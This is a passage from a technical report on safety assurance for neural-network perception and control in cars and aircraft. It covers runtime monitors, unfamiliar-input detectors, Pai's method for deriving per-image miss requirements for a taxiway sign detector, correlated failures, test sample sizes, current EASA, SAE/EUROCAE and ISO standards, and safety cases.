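| 0.1 seconds | 17.6 seconds | 17.3 seconds | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 seconds | 14.5 seconds | 23.7 seconds | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.3 seconds | 12.7 seconds | 37.7 seconds | 28.5% | 35.7% |

The times to collision are 10th percentiles, so a tenth of the measured times were at or below the figure shown. With long delays, the backups kept the car much further from a collision but made it leave its lane more often. At an average delay of 0.1 seconds, the backups made both measures worse, though they increased the typical gap to other vehicles.

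Changing the settings would not have removed the problem. At an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the lowest lane-departure probability possible under the model was 16.4%, compared with 11.5% for the network alone in simulation. The backup needed better steering rules. An engineer who counted only rear-end collisions when estimating q would have missed the problem.

Su and colleagues changed the model's transition probabilities by up to 15% and found that the median results stayed close to the originals. This supports using the method to compare designs, but it provides little evidence about rates near 10⁻⁹, because all the measured probabilities are far higher and the model's inputs come from an assumed delay distribution and ordinary simulation.

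### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The monitors described so far check physical quantities, commands or delays. Another kind checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. For example, it may compare the network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images and raise an alarm if they differ too much.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and monitors of the physical state detect different problems. He, Yu and colleagues' runway network failed once the wing cast a shadow. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might flag the shadow before the aircraft left the centre line. A monitor of the physical state would react only to the aircraft's movement, and would need another source for the aircraft's position, such as satellite navigation. But it would also react if the network made the same mistake on a familiar image.

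Su and colleagues name unfamiliar inputs as a major risk for learned controllers, but their monitor reacts only to delay, so their results include no detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. If 80% of unsafe commands come from such inputs, its coverage is

c = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

Even with a perfect backup, this reduces the catastrophe rate only about fourfold.

False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. If the camera takes ten images a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones, the detector raises 360 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five alarms in a row would help little, because errors tend to persist from one image to the next. It would also delay the response to a real danger.

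A measured detection rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. A detector that flags 99% of foggy images may still miss an overturned lorry. To estimate what share of unfamiliar situations the detector will catch in operation, engineers would need to test it on a representative sample of them. Such a sample is hard to assemble because engineers know least about these situations.

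### When the monitor trusts the same sensors

A monitor can predict a car's path perfectly and still allow a crash if it has not detected a lorry in the way. In the wingman analysis, Hobbs and colleagues identify how a faulty sensor could create this risk by giving the same wrong position to both the network and the filter. The filter would then pass a dangerous command or even produce one.

Let λ be the rate of unsafe commands, and let s be the share of them caused by perception errors that also make the monitor miss them. The catastrophe rate is then at least λs. At λ = 10⁻³ per hour and s = 10%, it is at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, however good the rest of the monitor and the backup controller are. At the same λ, a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require s to be at most one in a million.

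One remedy is a separate source of information. In the proposed flight test, the pilot compares the instruments with the view from the cockpit. This is a good safeguard for that test, which would take place only in daylight and clear weather. An aircraft without a pilot needs another safeguard, such as separate sensors, but difficult conditions such as heavy rain may affect these sensors at the same time, as with two perception channels in a car.

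Hobbs and colleagues also require the filter to check whether its inputs are plausible, given their recent history and the aircraft's limits. If a reported position jumps by a kilometre in a tenth of a second, the filter can reject it and alert the pilot. But the filter may accept a slowly drifting position, or the output of a camera that has never detected the lorry, because neither changes suddenly.

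If engineers know the largest possible measurement error, the monitor can assume the worst case. If the measured distance to the lorry could be wrong by up to three metres, the monitor would start braking three metres earlier. This extra margin allows for errors in distance, but it doesn't help if the system fails to detect an object at all.

The objection is weakest where the monitor doesn't need the network's perception. A monitor that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area needs only the aircraft's motion and a stored boundary, so errors in interpreting camera images can't affect it, though a satellite navigation failure can. A monitor that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them, and if it uses another neural network to do so, engineers have to establish that network's failure rate too.

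## From a system target to a requirement on the network

Before engineers can test a perception network, they need to know how often it is allowed to be wrong. Aviation regulators limit the probability of a failure condition, such as a missing warning in the cockpit, but developers of neural networks measure errors per image. To turn the regulators' limit into a limit on errors per image, engineers start from a *quantitative safety objective*, the highest acceptable average probability of an adverse event. Engineers have long divided such objectives among hardware parts, but not among programs.

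*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes a method for neural networks and applies it to a braking aid that detects no-entry signs at airports.

### A warning on the taxiway

A forward-facing camera films while the aircraft taxis. A neural network checks each image for a no-entry sign, and a simple program warns the crew if the network detects one in enough images. The pilots watch for signs themselves, so the warning matters mainly when they are distracted. An earlier safety assessment therefore classed a missing warning as "minor", meaning it slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's workload. The limit for a minor failure condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

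The assessment used a fault tree to divide this limit among the possible causes. It allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved that figure because a four-hour flight involves two signs on average. The network and its confirmation program may therefore have a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one failure in 5,000 operations.

Standard practice is to put only hardware failures in such a tree. Pai also includes the network's mistakes. Butler and Finelli argued that a fixed program can fail at random because its inputs are random, and Pai applies much the same argument to the network. Machine learning researchers already try to measure the resulting failure probability, which they call the *generalisation error*.

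### Six detections in twelve images

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to work within 85 metres of the sign. A pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. The network examines about ten images a second, or 12 in that time.

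The program confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore overlooks the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then

Pr(sign overlooked) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images contain the misses. At p = 0.1, the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so the network may miss the sign in one image out of ten.

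The earlier assessment used a rougher approximation, which allowed a miss probability of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. With these values, the formula above gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ that the system overlooks a sign, which is twice the limit.

Lowering the threshold allows a worse network but makes false warnings more likely. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images that contain none. If these errors were independent, the probability that 12 such images trigger a false warning would be about 1 in 90,000 at a threshold of six and 1 in 5,400 at a threshold of five. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

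### Misses that come together

Consecutive images are a tenth of a second and about 1.5 metres apart, so if low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the network either misses the sign in all 12 images or detects it in all of them. The system then misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit, even though the network meets the requirement of 0.1 per image.

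The table covers cases between these extremes. It assumes that some signs are harder to detect than others, with miss probabilities that follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1. The correlation is between misses in two images of the same sign.

| Correlation | Probability of overlooking the sign | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
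| 0.5 | 0.073 | 360 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation only slightly above 0.01 uses up the whole margin. The actual correlation for images taken a tenth of a second apart is almost certainly much higher.

Pai concedes that the images aren't independent but defends assuming that they are. One of Pai's arguments is that the requirements meet the limit by construction because they are derived from it mathematically. This argument fails when misses are correlated, as the table shows.

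Pai also argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must then test the system against them with realistic, correlated images. This is a better defence, because one of the requirements is the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the network and confirmation program together. A network whose misses come in runs would fail that test. The 0.1 figure then gives developers a rough idea of how good the network has to be, but meeting it is not evidence that the system is safe.

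### How many samples a test needs

To decide how much data a test of the network needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. For the two to differ by more than ε with a probability of at most δ, the number of independent samples must be at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai takes δ = 0.001 and sets ε to half the gap between the required 0.1 and the maximum of 0.124:

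n = ln 2,000 / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

If the network misses the sign in 10% of these samples, engineers can be at least 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no more than 11.2%.

Twelve images from one approach to a sign are not 12 independent samples. If the engineers count only one image per approach, they need 26,393 approaches. They could instead use the approaches to test the whole system. About 15,000 approaches without an overlooked sign would support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and about 35,000 would support it with 99.9% confidence. This test remains valid however strongly the images within an approach are correlated. But even a system that overlooks one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit, has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without overlooking a sign.

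Testing on single images can also hide the most dangerous errors. Suppose the network never recognises one sign in 100 because the paint has faded, and misses the others in 10% of images. The average miss rate rises from 10% to only 10.9%, which is within the tolerance of 1.2 percentage points. But the system overlooks about 1% of signs, 50 times the limit.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution of images, which makes it conservative. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number of samples. Here it would give about 6,800. Hoeffding's inequality becomes more conservative at low error rates, because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. With ε = 2 × 10⁻⁴, it requires 95 million samples, compared with the 35,000 failure-free approaches that support an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at about the same confidence.

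Pai also suggests using the bound to choose the size of the training set, but the simple formula doesn't hold for training images. Training adjusts the weights to fit those images, so a low error on them may not carry over to new ones. A *generalisation bound* based on training data has to cover every network that the training could have produced. For a small network with a million 32-bit weights, the simplest such bound adds the logarithm of 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to the numerator. At Pai's tolerance, this requires about 77 billion images. Tighter bounds exist, but testing the finished network on images that its developers kept out of training is much easier.

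Even then, the bound applies only if the test images come from the operational distribution. Pai therefore includes in the requirements a careful description of the operating conditions and how often each occurs.

### Minor and catastrophic failures

A missing warning is minor because the pilots are still the main protection. If an aircraft taxied by itself and relied on this network alone, overlooking a sign could be far more serious. The table shows what stricter limits would require of the network if its share stayed the same.

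| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Allowed probability of overlooking a sign | Failure-free approaches for 95% confidence | Allowed misses per image, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 | 12% |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 million | 6% |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 150 million | 3% |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15 billion | 1.6% |

A hundred aircraft, each making three flights a day and approaching two signs per flight, would complete 15,000 approaches in 25 days and 15 billion in about 68,000 years.

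In the last column, the network has to improve only about eightfold to meet the catastrophic target, which is a million times stricter than the minor one, but only because the calculation assumes that images fail independently. If all 12 images fail together, the network has to become a million times better. Engineers can test whether the independence assumption does any harm at the minor level, but not at the catastrophic level. There, if the network never recognised one sign in five billion, those failures alone would use up the whole allowance.

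### Current rules for aircraft

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning systems that assist or cooperate with people, but its rules on machine learning are still proposals. Pai notes that the guidance proposes linking safety objectives to a network's measured performance but doesn't explain how to derive valid requirements.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and does not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these specifications to the existing rules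 for each area of aviation. EASA's status paper for a conference in September (EASA, 2026) lists only the first proposal.

The agency also published draft guidance on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft covers reinforcement learning and highly automated systems that may operate with no human user present.

The main technical standard is unfinished too. SAE International and EUROCAE, standards bodies based in the United States and Europe, are writing it together under the name ARP6983/ED-324. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), they were working through about 1,800 comments in August 2025 and hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

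The planned first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than Level C of development assurance, which applies to software that could cause a major failure but nothing worse. Flight controls that could cause a catastrophe are therefore outside its scope, as is any controller trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

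The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance similarly distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn. It favours starting with lower-risk applications and relying on industry standards where possible.

### Current rules for cars

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the perception mistakes that ISO 26262 leaves out. The National Academies describe it as a complement for cases where a system meets a situation beyond its abilities or where people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers decide what remaining risk is acceptable, since the standard doesn't prescribe one failure rate for all vehicles. They also set *validation targets*, such as a number of test hours without a particular hazardous event.

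ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a safety process for AI components in road vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) shows how to apply it to machine learning, from the design of the AI system to its verification. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a documented argument that the product is acceptably safe. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 sets a numerical limit comparable to aviation's 10⁻⁹.

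UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 70 miles per hour. In 2025 the United Nations was drafting a broader regulation for automated driving systems. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the British government said it expected this regulation to require that a system be "free from unreasonable risk". The European Union's rules use similar wording but add an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour. Without such a figure, a manufacturer and a regulator must agree on what risk is unreasonable before anyone can derive a requirement for the network.

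### Assigning a probability to the network

Supporters of failure probabilities argue that developers need a way to decide how good a network must be. Reporting that a network finds 95% of signs doesn't show whether that is enough. For the braking aid, 95% would be more than enough if misses were independent, but far too little if they occurred together. A developer can use a fault tree to see this difference and to tell whether a second sensor would help more than further training.

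The National Academies describe safety engineering as reducing risk below a level that society tolerates, and reject the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe. Designers then try to divide the risk among subsystems and set a target for each. The tolerable level depends on the use, so an aircraft may face a stricter limit in commercial service than in military service. The National Academies also warn that a limit set too low can hold back innovation.

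The weakness is that engineers can put a failure probability into a fault tree long before anyone has evidence for it. A requirement of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ looks as definite as one of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but only the second is practical to test. The probability can also change in service, for example if an airport introduces signs in a new style.

### Relying on development assurance

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Under their draft, the hardware that runs the network can fail at random, but developers limit the network's own errors through controls on requirements, data, training and testing. This approach fits existing aviation standards and avoids claiming a failure rate that nobody could measure. The cap at Level C keeps networks away from functions where a hidden mistake could be catastrophic.

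But "correct" needs a definition for a perception network. A braking-aid network can meet Pai's requirement, and so count as correct, while still missing the sign in up to a tenth of images. The draft's developers say that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds". Someone has to choose those thresholds, and a system-level probability is the most obvious basis. The two approaches are therefore closer than they seem, at least for functions that allow some errors.

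The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. Halldale quotes it as saying that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace their decisions, and that AI should meet the same standards as other aircraft systems. Few large vision networks could meet these requirements today, whatever their measured error rate.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

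A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the braking aid, it could include the fault tree, the test results for whole approaches, records of how developers collected and labelled the images, and a plan for monitoring errors in service. The National Academies report that many industries present their safety measures this way. They add that the success of a safety case depends on defining the operating environment, because the evidence covers only conditions similar to those considered in the design.

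Supporters value safety cases because each type of evidence can cover a gap in another. For example, labelling records can show whether developers labelled the images properly, which test results can't, but tests are needed to estimate how often the network misses a sign. A written argument also lets a regulator challenge each assumption separately, such as the claim that misses are independent.

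The difficulty is deciding how much the combined evidence is worth. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to add up different kinds of evidence into a claim near 10⁻⁹ per hour, and even modest doubt can matter at the minor level. Suppose tests support a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for overlooking a sign, provided that the test images are representative. The engineers are 99% sure that they are. If they aren't, the probability could be 5%. The overall probability is then

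0.99 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴

This is 3.5 times the limit, and most of it comes from the 1% doubt about the images. Pai cites research on pedestrian detection that tries to include such doubts in the calculation, using a logic that gives each claim a degree of uncertainty. The result still depends on someone's estimate that the images are 99% likely to be representative, and testing on more images from the same collection doesn't improve that estimate.
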